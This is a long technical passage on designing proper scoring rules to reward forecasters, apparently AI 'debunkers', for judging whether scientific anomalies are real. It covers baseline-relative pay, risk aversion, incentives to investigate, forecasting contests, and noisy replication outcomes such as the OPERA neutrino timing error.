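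The baseline should be close to the real base rate. Metaculus, a forecasting site, uses a baseline of 50% for yes-or-no questions in its Baseline score, a rescaled logarithmic score. By the formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who stated 5% from start to finish on all 1,000 anomalies would average about +71, while the site's average up to November 2023 was +13. That high score would reflect only the rarity of discoveries. A smaller mistake in the baseline costs money, but forecasters still do best by stating what they believe. If the laboratory sets 10% when the real rate is 5%, someone who always states 5% earns 2.5 over the pool, and the informed debunker earns 13.7.

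Peirce's measure gave zero to every constant answer, but Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score can do this if it averages a separate score for each claim. Baseline pay, for example, gives zero to a constant 5%, but a constant 0% loses 0.0025 per claim and a constant 50% loses 0.2025. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more fundamental than treating constant answers alike, and putting equal treatment first can skew forecasts. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) examines SEEPS, a score for rainfall forecasts designed to treat constant answers alike. SEEPS favors wetter forecasts in dry climates and drier ones in wet climates, even when forecasters have the same information, much as Peirce's measure favors extra "discovery" verdicts when discoveries are rare.

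### When the baseline spoils the incentive

Forecasters often report improvement over a baseline as a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's penalty to the baseline's. The informed debunker's skill score is 0.235. If the laboratory fixes the divisor in advance, for example at 0.0475, the score stays proper and only the unit of pay changes. Dividing by a penalty that depends on the same outcomes can badly distort the forecaster's incentive to report honestly.

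Suppose the laboratory divides the debunker's penalty by the baseline's separately for each claim, with a baseline of 5%. The baseline's penalty is 0.9025 if the claim is a discovery and 0.0025 if it is an artifact, so the debunker's squared error counts 361 times as much on an artifact as on a discovery. A debunker whose estimate is 44% then gets the best expected score by stating about 0.2%, and the laboratory would again get "artifact" every time. *Kairosis* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, notes that a ratio of this kind is not in general strictly proper unless the baseline scores the same under either outcome. For a yes-or-no question, that requires a baseline of 50%.

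The distortion is milder if the laboratory divides the average penalty for a whole batch by b(1 − b), where b is now the share of discoveries in that batch. Suppose replications settle claims in batches of 20, and the laboratory ignores any batch with no discoveries because the divisor would be zero. If one claim has a 44% chance of being real and the other 19 have a 5% chance each, the debunker minimizes its expected penalty by stating about 51% for the promising claim. Exaggerating helps because a high number goes unpenalized when every claim in the batch proves to be an artifact. Gneiting and Raftery report Murphy's finding that the gain from such misstatements becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, and they reject a later claim that the Brier skill score is proper in general.

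Researchers still compute the baseline from the evaluation data. *GenCast* (2023), on a machine-learning weather model, does this for its skill score. That should do little harm when grading a finished model on a very large sample, but it would be riskier when rewarding a debunker on a few dozen settled claims. A skill score may or may not be proper. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, includes a proof that its Brier skill score is strictly proper.

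Subtraction is safer than division. If the laboratory subtracts the debunker's average penalty from b(1 − b), again using the batch's own b, honesty is still optimal because this baseline depends only on the outcomes. The drawback is that a debunker that always states 5% now loses a little whenever the batch's share of discoveries differs from 5%. Subtraction goes wrong, however, if the baseline depends on the debunker's own forecasts. If the baseline were the debunker's average forecast, the debunker could add 20 percentage points to every probability and earn the same total.

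### Brier and logarithmic scores on rare events

Under any strictly proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, but two such rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, this can persist however much data there is. For a debunker, the difference matters most when a confident dismissal proves wrong. The Brier penalty on a single claim is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If a claim turns out to be a discovery, the logarithmic penalty is 3.8 for a debunker that gave it a 2.1% chance, 6.9 for one that gave it 0.1%, and infinite for one that gave it zero.

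In the table below, the debunker keeps stating 44.1% for the claims it flags but becomes overconfident about the 932 claims it dismisses, 2.1% of which are real. The improvements are relative to stating 5% for every claim, which has a logarithmic score of 0.199.

| Stated for dismissed claims | Brier score | Improvement | Logarithmic score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (honest) | 0.0363 | 23.5% | 0.143 | 27.8% |
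| 0.1% | 0.0367 | 22.7% | 0.186 | 6.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.0368 | 22.6% | 0.231 | −16.3% |
| 0% | 0.0368 | 22.6% | infinite | none |

The Brier score barely penalizes a debunker for dismissing every unflagged claim with complete certainty. The debunker keeps almost all of its advantage, even though 20 of those claims are discoveries. Under the logarithmic score, a debunker that states 0.01% for those claims does worse than the constant answer, and a single discovery among claims it rated at zero would make its total score infinitely bad, however well it did afterwards. The two scores differ because the logarithmic score gives much more weight to decision thresholds near zero. Few users care about the difference between 2% and 0.01%, but it matters to anyone deciding whether a very cheap test is worth running on a very important claim.

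An unlimited penalty is impractical because no debunker can pay an infinite fine and one mistaken replication could dominate the score. Metaculus restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the penalty to 6.9. It warns users that moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to their score if they are right and subtracts 2.3 if they are wrong. A limit like this keeps the rule strictly proper for beliefs inside the range, but every belief below 0.1% is then reported as 0.1%. For a debunker, the limit should be well below the smallest probability that would affect anyone's decision. A laboratory has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score if it uses the debunker to discard thousands of claims permanently, because the Brier score is weakest for those dismissals. There is little reason to prefer it if the laboratory replicates nothing below 5%.

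### Debunkers that dislike risk

The proofs above assume that the debunker wants the highest expected payment and doesn't care how much the payment varies. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) treats this as a limitation of strictly proper rules, which guarantee that honesty is the best strategy only for risk-neutral agents.

In an example from Liu and Saona (2026), *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the stated probability and x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Stating 75% yields 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Stating 50% yields 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will give up the extra 6.25 on average and state 50%. Earlier research that they review found more generally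 that risk-averse forecasters shift their reports toward 50%.

Baseline-relative pay changes the direction in which a risk-averse debunker shades its answer. The safe answer is now the baseline, since stating 5% earns zero whatever the outcome. Suppose a debunker has the kind of risk aversion that Liu and Saona model, strong enough that it would accept a sure 0.38 in place of an even chance of 1 or nothing. If it believes a claim has a 44% chance of being real, its best answer is about 46% under the plain Brier score and about 32% under baseline-relative pay. Adding a function of the outcome to the score leaves the best answer unchanged only for a risk-neutral agent. For a risk-averse one, subtracting the baseline's score makes the constant answer somewhat attractive again.

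Smaller payments help. The same debunker would state about 42% if the laboratory cut all baseline-relative payments to a tenth, but it would also have less reason to investigate. If the laboratory knows exactly how the debunker values money, which it rarely will, it can adjust each payment so that its value to the debunker, rather than the amount, follows a proper rule. Liu and Saona show that if payments depend only on the report and the outcome, few kinds of rule keep agents honest however risk-averse they are. Except at reports of complete certainty, these rules either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount when the outcome the agent called more likely happens and a smaller fixed amount when it doesn't, which is again payment for correct verdicts.

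Paying the debunker by lottery can keep its attitude to risk from distorting the probability it reports. The laboratory sets a fixed prize and turns the score into a chance of winning it, so a Brier penalty of 0.2 gives the debunker an 80% chance. Any agent that would rather win than lose maximizes its chance of winning by minimizing its expected Brier penalty, which means stating its real belief. Liu and Saona credit Lambert (2011) with the general result that random payments of fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities from agents with a wide range of attitudes to risk.

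A program that learns by maximizing average reward has no aversion to risk in its objective, so this objection applies less directly to AI debunkers than to people. The objection applies more directly if the laboratory adds another rule to the score, such as keeping only the debunker with the highest total, because a debunker that is behind then has a reason to gamble. Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score and gives nothing to anyone whose total is negative. It calls this method "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters when there are enough independent questions, but concedes that someone with a total near zero might win slightly more by exaggerating.

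## Whether the score pays for investigation

A strictly proper rule rewards a debunker for stating its real belief, even if it formed that belief without looking at any data. A debunker that knows only that the base rate is 5% can honestly report 5% for every claim. Whether it should investigate depends on how much a better-informed belief would raise its expected score, and on how much effort the investigation takes.

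In the running example, the pay is 1 minus the Brier penalty, on a scale of 0 to 1. The informed debunker earns only 0.0112 more per claim than one that always says 5%. If the laboratory pays at most $100 per forecast, checking a claim is worth $1.12 to the debunker, so a check that uses $2 of computing time isn't worth running. The maximum would have to rise to about $180 to cover that cost.

The laboratory can raise the payments as far as its budget allows. For a model in training, what matters is the size of the reward relative to any penalty for using computing time. But higher payments increase the effects of luck and skill in the same proportion, so at any scale the informed debunker needs about 380 settled claims before its expected lead over the constant answer reaches two standard errors. A rule that creates a stronger incentive within the same range of payments would help with both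 problems.

### Putting the bend at the base rate

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, model a forecaster who starts with the same belief as the payer and decides whether to investigate. They look for the proper scoring rule that creates the largest gap in expected pay between investigating and not investigating, with every payment between 0 and 1. Without those limits, no rule would be best, because doubling all the payments would double the gap.

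The curve G from the previous section helps explain their answer. Apart from an amount that depends only on the outcome, an honest debunker's expected score is the height of the curve at its belief. Before investigating, its belief is 5%. Afterwards, its belief is 44.1% for 6.8% of claims and 2.1% for the rest, which still averages 5%. If the curve were straight between 2.1% and 44.1%, its average height at the two new beliefs would equal its height at 5%, and investigating would not raise the expected score. The gain from investigating therefore comes entirely from bends within that range, and a bend at 5% contributes the most. The Brier score's curve bends evenly from 0 to 1, so 58% of its bend is outside the range and adds nothing to the gain.

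Li and colleagues prove that the best rule has a V-shaped curve with its tip at the starting belief. In the running example, a debunker that reports a probability above 5% scores x − 0.05, where x is again 1 for a discovery and 0 for an artifact. One that reports a probability below 5% scores 0.05 − x.

| Report and outcome | Claims | Pay per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5%, discovery | 30 | +0.95 | +28.5 |
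| Above 5%, artifact | 38 | −0.05 | −1.9 |
| Below 5%, discovery | 20 | −0.95 | −19.0 |
| Below 5%, artifact | 912 | +0.05 | +45.6 |
| All claims | 1,000 | +0.053 | +53.2 |

A debunker that always gives the same answer scores zero over the pool, whichever side of 5% it picks. Scores range from −0.95 to +0.95, a span of 1.9, so the gain on a scale of 0 to 1 is 0.0532 / 1.9 = 0.028. That is about 2.5 times the gain under the Brier score. A check with a penalty of 0.02 per claim is now worth running, and the informed debunker's lead reaches two standard errors after about 150 claims instead of 380.

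The gain is also Peirce's measure times a constant. If b is the base rate, the average pay in the table is 2b(1 − b) × (hit rate − false-alarm rate). Rescaling divides it by 2(1 − b), which leaves

gain = b × (hit rate − false-alarm rate) = 0.05 × 0.56 = 0.028

The V-shaped rule is therefore equivalent to giving a bonus of 19 for correct "discovery" verdicts, with "discovery" relabeled "above 5%". The rule was designed to reward effort, but it again scores verdicts, with the threshold at the base rate instead of one half.

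This version is also much cheaper if the laboratory can't collect fines. The laboratory can pay 1 for a discovery if the debunker put its probability of being a discovery above 5%, 1/19 for an artifact if the debunker put that probability below 5%, and nothing otherwise. An informed debunker then earns 78 over the pool, 28 more than someone who gives the same answer every time. Under a Brier score that allows any probability and never pays less than zero, the informed debunker earns 963.7, only 11.2 more than someone who gives the same answer every time.

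### What the V-shaped rule gives up

The V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper. A debunker that believes a claim has a 44% chance of being real has the same expected score whether it states 6%, 44% or 100%, so the laboratory learns only whether the belief is above or below the base rate. *ElicitationGPT* (2024), which uses the rule to score written reviews, notes that asking whether the belief is higher or lower than the starting belief would work equally well. The laboratory can't use the answers to rank the 68 flagged claims, just as it couldn't use yes-or-no verdicts.

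Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of any strictly proper rule restores strict propriety and barely weakens the incentive to investigate. With nine parts V-shaped score and one part Brier score, the gain from investigating is 0.026, and each claim has a unique best report again. But the reward for precision is weak, since stating 6% instead of 44% lowers the debunker's score by only 0.015 on average.

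The laboratory needs only a rough estimate of the base rate, and it doesn't need to know what the debunker is likely to find. If it puts the tip at 10% instead of 5%, the gain falls only from 0.028 to 0.026. The gain disappears if the tip is below 2.1% or above 44.1%, because no finding can then move the debunker's belief across the tip.

The V-shaped rule's advantage over the Brier score is largest when evidence is weak. Under the Brier score, the gain from investigating is the average squared change in belief, while under the V-shaped rule it is proportional to the average size of the change. If an investigation moves beliefs half as far, the gain falls by half under the V-shaped rule and by three quarters under the Brier score. According to Li and colleagues, when the best rule offers a gain of c, the Brier score may offer as little as c². They also show that if the payer doesn't know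 the starting belief, no single rule can improve on the Brier score's worst case by more than a fixed factor. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the Brier and logarithmic scores are each the best choice under some kinds of partial knowledge.

Liu and Saona show that even with a risk-averse agent, the scoring rule that best rewards investigation still comes from a function with two straight pieces that meet at the starting belief, provided the payer knows how risk-averse the agent is.

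### Investigating in several steps

Li and colleagues' forecaster decides only once whether to investigate, but a debunker usually works in stages. It might first check every claim quickly and then spend longer on the ones that survive. In the running example, the first stage produces the 68 flags, and the second could separate the 20 strongest, which have an 80% chance of being real, from the other 48, which have a 29% chance.

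| Rule, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Gain per claim from flagging | Further gain from sorting the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0112 | 0.0036 |
| V-shaped, tip at 5% | 0.0280 | 0 |
| Nine parts V-shaped, one part Brier | 0.0263 | 0.0004 |
| Correct verdicts (V-shaped, tip at 50%) | 0 | 0.0120 |

The V-shaped rule doesn't reward the second stage, because both groups of flags are already above 5%. Rewarding correct verdicts gives no credit for the first stage alone, because a claim with a 44% chance of being a discovery still gets the verdict "artifact". The Brier score rewards both stages, so it is a better choice for a laboratory that wants its debunker to keep investigating after the first result.

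*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies a forecaster who can keep buying evidence. *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (Noarov, 2020) illustrates the problem with a weather forecaster who can simulate the next day as often as she likes, at a cost of c per simulation. She starts out thinking every chance of rain equally likely. After n simulations, h of them rainy, she puts the chance of rain at (h + 1)/(n + 2). She runs another simulation only if she expects it to raise her pay by more than c.

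Each extra simulation matters less than the one before. It moves her estimate by roughly 1/n, and the expected gain depends on the square of that movement and on how sharply the curve G bends at her estimate. If p is the true chance of rain and G″(p) is the sharpness of the bend, she stops after about

n ≈ √( p(1 − p)G″(p) / 2c )

simulations. Her error shrinks with the square root of n, so it is proportional to the fourth root of c. To halve the error, the payer must multiply the payments by 16 or find a way to make each test 16 times cheaper.

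For a Brier score on a scale of 0 to 1, G″ is 2 everywhere, and the formula becomes √(p(1 − p)/c). The score therefore justifies fewer tests for rare events, with less than half as many at a probability of 5% as at 50%, and a fifth as many at 1%. The logarithmic score's curve bends more sharply near 0 and 1, by exactly enough to cancel p(1 − p), so it justifies the same number of tests at every probability. For a debunker that works mostly on unlikely claims, this is a second reason to prefer the logarithmic score, besides its heavier penalty for confident dismissals that prove wrong.

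Neyman and colleagues also find the rule that gives the smallest average error when tests are cheap, after adjusting all rules so that a perfectly informed forecaster earns the same under each. The average error exceeds that minimum by about 3% with the logarithmic score, 10% with the Brier score and 17% with the spherical score, another standard strictly proper rule. If large errors matter much more than small ones, the Brier score is nearly optimal.

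These percentages may not carry over to anomalies. The model starts with every probability equally likely, which is far from true of a pool with 5% discoveries. Even a forecaster who has learned the exact chance of rain can't be sure whether it will rain, whereas enough evidence about an anomaly should push its probability towards 0 or 1. The diminishing return on repeated tests of the same kind probably carries over better than the percentages do.

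### Debunkers that choose their claims

So far the debunker has had to answer every claim. If it can choose which claims to answer, it has a reason to pick easy ones. Suppose the laboratory grades debunkers by their average score on the claims they answer, where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. The informed debunker averages 0.979 on the 932 claims it dismisses and 0.753 on the 68 it flags. By declining to answer the 68, it raises its average from 0.964 to 0.979, and the laboratory loses the only forecasts that would have helped it decide which claims to investigate.

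Paying for improvement on the baseline removes this temptation, because the flagged claims are then the valuable ones, but it gives a debunker who is free to choose a reason to look first for groups of claims where the laboratory's baseline is out of date, and only then to investigate. Expected pay depends only on how far the debunker's belief is from the 5% baseline, not on how the debunker arrived at it. If everyone knows that half the claims in some group are real, perhaps because they passed a stricter filter, stating 50% for each earns 0.20 on average with no work, which is 18 times what investigation earns on an average claim.

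A debunker that pays for its own computing will also prefer claims it can settle with one look at a sensor log. For a while, that is an efficient way to work through the pool. But it leaves the claims that need long or expensive checks for last, and the debunker would probably have kept putting off a case like the solar neutrino deficit.

The simplest remedy is for the laboratory to assign the claims, set a separate baseline for each recognizable group, and treat an unanswered claim as a report of the baseline. The laboratory still chooses which claims to test, and that choice can distort honest reporting in a different way.

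In one situation, letting the debunker choose which claim is scored strengthens its incentive to investigate. Li and colleagues consider a forecaster that makes one effort to learn about many questions at once, such as a student grading a classmate's work on several criteria. Suppose a debunker investigates a batch of 20 claims, each with an even chance of being real, and the investigation has a 1 in 20 chance of settling any given claim. If the laboratory averages V-shaped scores over the batch, the expected gain is only 0.025, because most claims stay unsettled. If the debunker can pick one claim to be scored on after investigating all 20, the expected gain is 0.32, because it will usually have settled at least one. But its other 19 reports then don't affect its score, so it has no incentive to make them accurate.

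### A prize for the top scorer

Many forecasting contests reward only the forecaster with the best total score, which can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a number above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

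When discoveries are rare, the same reasoning pushes forecasts toward zero. Suppose one debunker gives a claim a 5% chance of being real and its rival says 3%. If the first debunker reports 5%, it wins the prize only if the claim is real. If it reports 2%, it has a 95% chance of winning by its own estimate. The rival has the same reason to go lower still, so a contest over a single claim again produces a debunker that always says "artifact", even though the underlying score is strictly proper.

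People do act on such incentives. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. He modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasters can still gain by misstating their probabilities when a contest covers many claims. In one example, a forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, and her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If everyone is honest, she wins when more than 70% of the events go the more likely way. If she states 70% instead of 90%, she needs only 60% of them to. Over dozens of events this barely raises her chance of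 winning, but nothing else is at stake, so she has no reason not to misstate every probability by 20 points. A clear leader hedges in this way to protect her lead, while weak forecasters exaggerate to give themselves a chance. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and are unsure enough about each other's reports.

Claims that share a cause make the problem worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a set of questions that depend on the 2024 US election. A good forecaster would average over both possible winners, but a model that treated one result as certain and happened to be right will probably rank first. In a pool of anomalies, one calibration fault might explain 30 signals from the same detector, and a debunker that treats the fault as certain would finish either first or last.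 A developer that keeps whichever model scores best on such a pool is running this kind of contest, even if it offers no prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty the uniquely best strategy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and a single event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

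where scores are between 0 and 1. The others' scores don't depend on the forecaster's own report, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her expected score. If one debunker states 2.1%, another states 44.1%, and the claim proves to be an artifact, the first has a 60% chance of the prize and the second has 40%. For many events, they propose holding a separate lottery for each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning then approaches certainty as the number of independent events grows.

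That can take a very long time when discoveries are rare. In the running example, the informed debunker has about a 50.6% chance of winning each lottery against a rival that always says 5%. After 1,000 claims, it has only a 64% chance of winning the prize. Comparing total Brier scores would pick it out more than 99% of the time, provided both had been honest. The method with many lotteries also guarantees honesty only if forecasters think what they learn about one event tells them nothing about the others, and that assumption fails when claims share a detector.

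Organizers of human contests have reason to accept these problems, because one large prize attracts publicity and is easier to administer than many small payments. Neither reason applies when a laboratory rewards software, so the laboratory can give each debunker its own score as the reward.

### Copies of the same forecast

Paying each debunker separately rewards copying. If one debunker investigates and publishes 44%, nine others can repeat the number and collect the same pay. Over the whole running example, the laboratory would pay 112 for information worth 11.2 under its own rule.

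The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule prevents this by having debunkers report in turn and paying each one only for improving on the previous report. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) defines a forecaster's payment as the score of the new report minus the score of the report it replaces. A forecaster can't change the earlier report, so subtracting its score doesn't affect the incentive to be honest. Baseline-relative pay is the simplest case, with the laboratory's 5% as the first report.

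Suppose one debunker raises a flagged claim from 5% to 44.1%, and a second investigates further and moves it to 80% or 29.2%. With Brier scores, the first debunker expects to earn 0.153 and the second 0.054. A third that repeats the latest number earns zero. According to *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), the logarithmic score pays a trader b log(p′/p) for changing the probability of the actual outcome from p to p′. Here b is a constant that sets the size of the payments.

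Splitting a report into steps doesn't earn more either. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) explains that consecutive changes pay the same in total as one change to the same final number. Going from 5% to 20% and then to 44% earns the same as going straight from 5% to 44%. The total the laboratory pays for a claim therefore depends only on the first and last reports. With a 5% start and Brier scores, that total cannot exceed 0.9025, however many debunkers take part.

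A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only from forecasters that ignore how a report will affect their later scores. A debunker that can report more than once may score higher by withholding what it knows at first. In Ban's example, each piece of evidence about a number is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so two pieces that err in opposite directions reveal the number exactly. An expert gets one piece on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public gets one on Monday. If the expert publishes on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public will know the answer on Monday. If she keeps quiet, there is a 75% chance that she can announce it herself on Tuesday, and waiting gives her a higher expected score under the logarithmic rule.

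Ban considers three remedies. Paying everyone the final forecast's score makes honesty worthwhile but attracts people with nothing to contribute. Paying forecasters only their lowest score discourages second reports, so evidence that arrives later may go unreported. Ban favors reducing the pay for later reports steeply enough that waiting is never profitable, and shows that under mild conditions this works unless the forecasters' evidence is perfectly correlated. For debunkers, the reduction would have to be gradual enough that a slow, careful check is still profitable.

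## What counts as the true outcome

The scoring formulas so far assume that the laboratory eventually learns the truth about each claim. In practice, it observes only the result of a further test and scores the debunker on that. A debunker that maximizes its expected score will therefore forecast the test result, even when it expects the test to be wrong about the claim.

### Four ways to repeat a result

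Repeat tests differ in how much of the original work they reuse. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, distinguish reproduction (the same analysis on the same data) from robustness checks (a different analysis on the same data). Replication tests the same question on data the original study didn't use. A replication is independent if it also uses a different instrument or team.

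| Test | What it reuses | Artifacts it can expose | Artifacts it tends to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Data and analysis | Coding slips, misreported numbers | Anything wrong with the data or the method |
| Robustness check | Data | Results that depend on one choice of model or filter | Faults in the data, most chance patterns |
| Replication | Often the instrument and team | Chance patterns, models fitted too closely to one dataset | Persistent instrument faults |
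| Independent replication | Only the question | Faults of one instrument or team | Errors that both teams share |

An independent test helps only if it differs from the original in the respect that is in doubt. A second telescope observing the same patch of sky at BICEP2's single frequency would have recorded the same polarized dust, and under a careless resolution rule, that would have counted as confirmation of gravitational waves.

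### How OPERA replicated an artifact

In September 2011, physicists at OPERA, an underground detector at Gran Sasso in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. By their calculation, chance would produce an effect this large less than once in a million tries. A debunker still had good reason to doubt the result. The neutrinos' apparent speed exceeded that of light by about 25 parts in a million, but neutrinos from a 1987 supernova had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although at much lower energies.

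CERN normally sent its protons in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds, so nobody could tell which moment of a burst had produced a given neutrino. The team compared the shape of the bursts with the spread of arrival times, and an error in that comparison could have created the effect. To test this, CERN sent bunches about 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, which let the team time each neutrino. The anomaly replicated, with the 20 selected neutrinos arriving about 62 nanoseconds early on average.

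The cause was in the timing system, which both runs had used. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, revised 2012) describes the results of that winter's checks. The time signal sent to the detector's master clock through 8.3 km of optical fiber was taking 73 nanoseconds longer than it had in 2006 and 2007. Because a cable was not properly connected, less light reached the receiving electronics and they responded late. The master clock also ran slightly fast, which had hidden part of the error. In the corrected main analysis, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8. In the short-bunch run, they arrived 1.9 nanoseconds late, give or take 3.7.

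Data collected for other purposes showed when the fault began. Some cosmic-ray particles crossed both OPERA and LVD, another detector 160 meters away. The difference between the two detectors' recorded times jumped in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, so the fault covered the whole period of the velocity measurement. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports that ICARUS, a third detector in the same laboratory, timed seven neutrinos from the short bunches and that they travelled at the speed of light on average.

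Adam and colleagues explain that the short-bunch run was meant to rule out errors from the pulse shapes and their statistical treatment, and it did. But it would have been a poor way to settle the whole claim. If its result had been scored as the true outcome in November 2011, a debunker that gave faster-than-light neutrinos a 1% chance would have received a Brier penalty of 0.98, even though it was right.

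### Thirteen definitions of success

Even with a suitable test, people can disagree about whether it confirmed the claim. Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 social and behavioral science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Their work was part of SCORE, a program that the US defense research agency DARPA funded to assess the credibility of published research, partly by checking human and machine forecasts against replications. The new result was statistically significant in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% if each paper counts once. For another 8.8% of the claims, it was significant in the opposite direction.

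The team then applied thirteen criteria of success that researchers have proposed, as far as each paper's statistics allowed. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. The strictest criterion requires the original effect to lie inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, so a replication can fail by finding a real effect that is much smaller than the original, or even larger. The most lenient requires only that the original and new results be significant when pooled, which favors success because every original result was positive. The median correlation between pairs of criteria was only 0.51.

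The two main approaches can produce opposite outcomes from the same data. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 1,000 participants finds 0.10. The replication result is clearly significant in the original direction, so the claim replicates by that criterion. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.16, which excludes 0.25, so the claim fails by the strictest criterion.

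A forecaster therefore needs to know the criterion before stating a probability. Suppose a forecaster expects the lenient criterion and states 74.8% for every paper, but the payer uses the strict one. The average Brier penalty would be about 0.21 higher than if the forecaster had stated 28.6%, because the difference is the square of the gap between the two rates. The penalty would roughly double because of a misunderstanding unrelated to skill. The laboratory should also say in advance which instrument will supply the data, who will judge the result, and what happens to the payment if the result is unclear. SCORE had its replication plans peer-reviewed and registered before the work began, which left little room to choose a convenient criterion afterwards.

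These rates are not direct evidence of how many anomalies in physics or astronomy are discoveries. They don't even measure the share of social science claims that are true. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share a confound or a faulty measure, as OPERA's two runs shared a cable. They also warn that a replication may miss a real effect because of bad luck, flawed execution or an unnoticed difference in conditions.

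### When a replication can be wrong

A fairly small error rate can do a lot of damage when discoveries are rare, as the running example shows. Suppose a replication confirms 90% of discoveries and 5% of artifacts. The expected results across the 1,000 anomalies are as follows.

| | Replication confirms | Replication fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Artifact | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
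| Total | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

Just over half of the confirmed claims are artifacts, while only 5 of the roughly 900 failed claims are discoveries, so a failure is much more trustworthy than a confirmation. The base rate causes this imbalance, as it did for the debunker's own flags.

If a debunker believes a claim has probability p of being a discovery, its probability that the replication will confirm the claim is

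0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p

Under a strictly proper rule that scores reports against the replication's result, the debunker should report its probability that the replication will succeed. That is 42.5% for a flagged claim with a 44.1% chance of being real, and 6.8% for a dismissed claim with a 2.1% chance. Its honest reports always fall between 5% and 90%. The laboratory can recover the debunker's probability that the claim is real by subtracting 0.05 from the report and dividing the result by 0.85, provided it uses the same error rates as the debunker.

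The errors weaken the incentives, though. Under the Brier score, the gain from investigating falls from 0.0112 to 0.0081 per claim, or 72% (0.85²) of its earlier value. The logarithmic score also loses most of its advantage in penalizing overconfident dismissals. With a perfect test, stating 0.01% for claims that have a 2.1% chance of being real adds 0.094 to the expected logarithmic penalty. With the imperfect test, a debunker with the same overconfidence states 5.0% instead of 6.8%, which adds 0.003.

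Repeating only the confirmations takes fairly little work, because only about 92 claims would need a second replication. If the errors in the two tests are independent, about 43 claims would pass both, and 94% of those would be discoveries. However, the two tests together would miss 19% of the discoveries instead of 10%.

### Correcting the payment for known error rates

The laboratory can also keep asking for the probability of a discovery and adjust the payment. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to do this for any strictly proper rule. Let m be the share of discoveries that the test misses and f the share of artifacts that it falsely confirms. If S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) are the payments the debunker would get for stating r if the truth were known, the corrected payments are

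if the test confirms: [(1 − f)S(r, 1) − mS(r, 0)] / (1 − m − f)

if the test fails: [(1 − m)S(r, 0) − fS(r, 1)] / (1 − m − f)

This assumes that m + f < 1. If m + f = 1, the test confirms discoveries and artifacts equally often, so its result carries no information about the claim.

The formula works by overpaying for a confirmation and overcharging for a failure by just enough to cancel the test's mistakes. With m = 0.10 and f = 0.05, and payments relative to the 5% baseline, a debunker that states 44.1% would earn +0.590 for a known discovery and −0.192 for a known artifact. The corrected payments are +0.682 for a confirmation and −0.238 for a failure. If the claim is real, the test confirms it 90% of the time, and the average is

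0.90 × 0.682 − 0.10 × 0.238 = 0.590

If the claim is an artifact, the test confirms it 5% of the time, and the debunker's average score is −0.192. In both cases its expected score is the same as if the laboratory had known the truth, so stating its real belief is still its best strategy.

The correction leaves the noise in place and widens the gap between the scores for confirmation and failure by a factor of 1/(1 − m − f). That factor is only 1.18 in the running example, but it would be 5 for a test that missed half of all discoveries and falsely confirmed 30% of artifacts. The informed debunker in the running example now needs about 510 settled claims, up from 380, before its expected lead over the constant answer reaches two standard errors.

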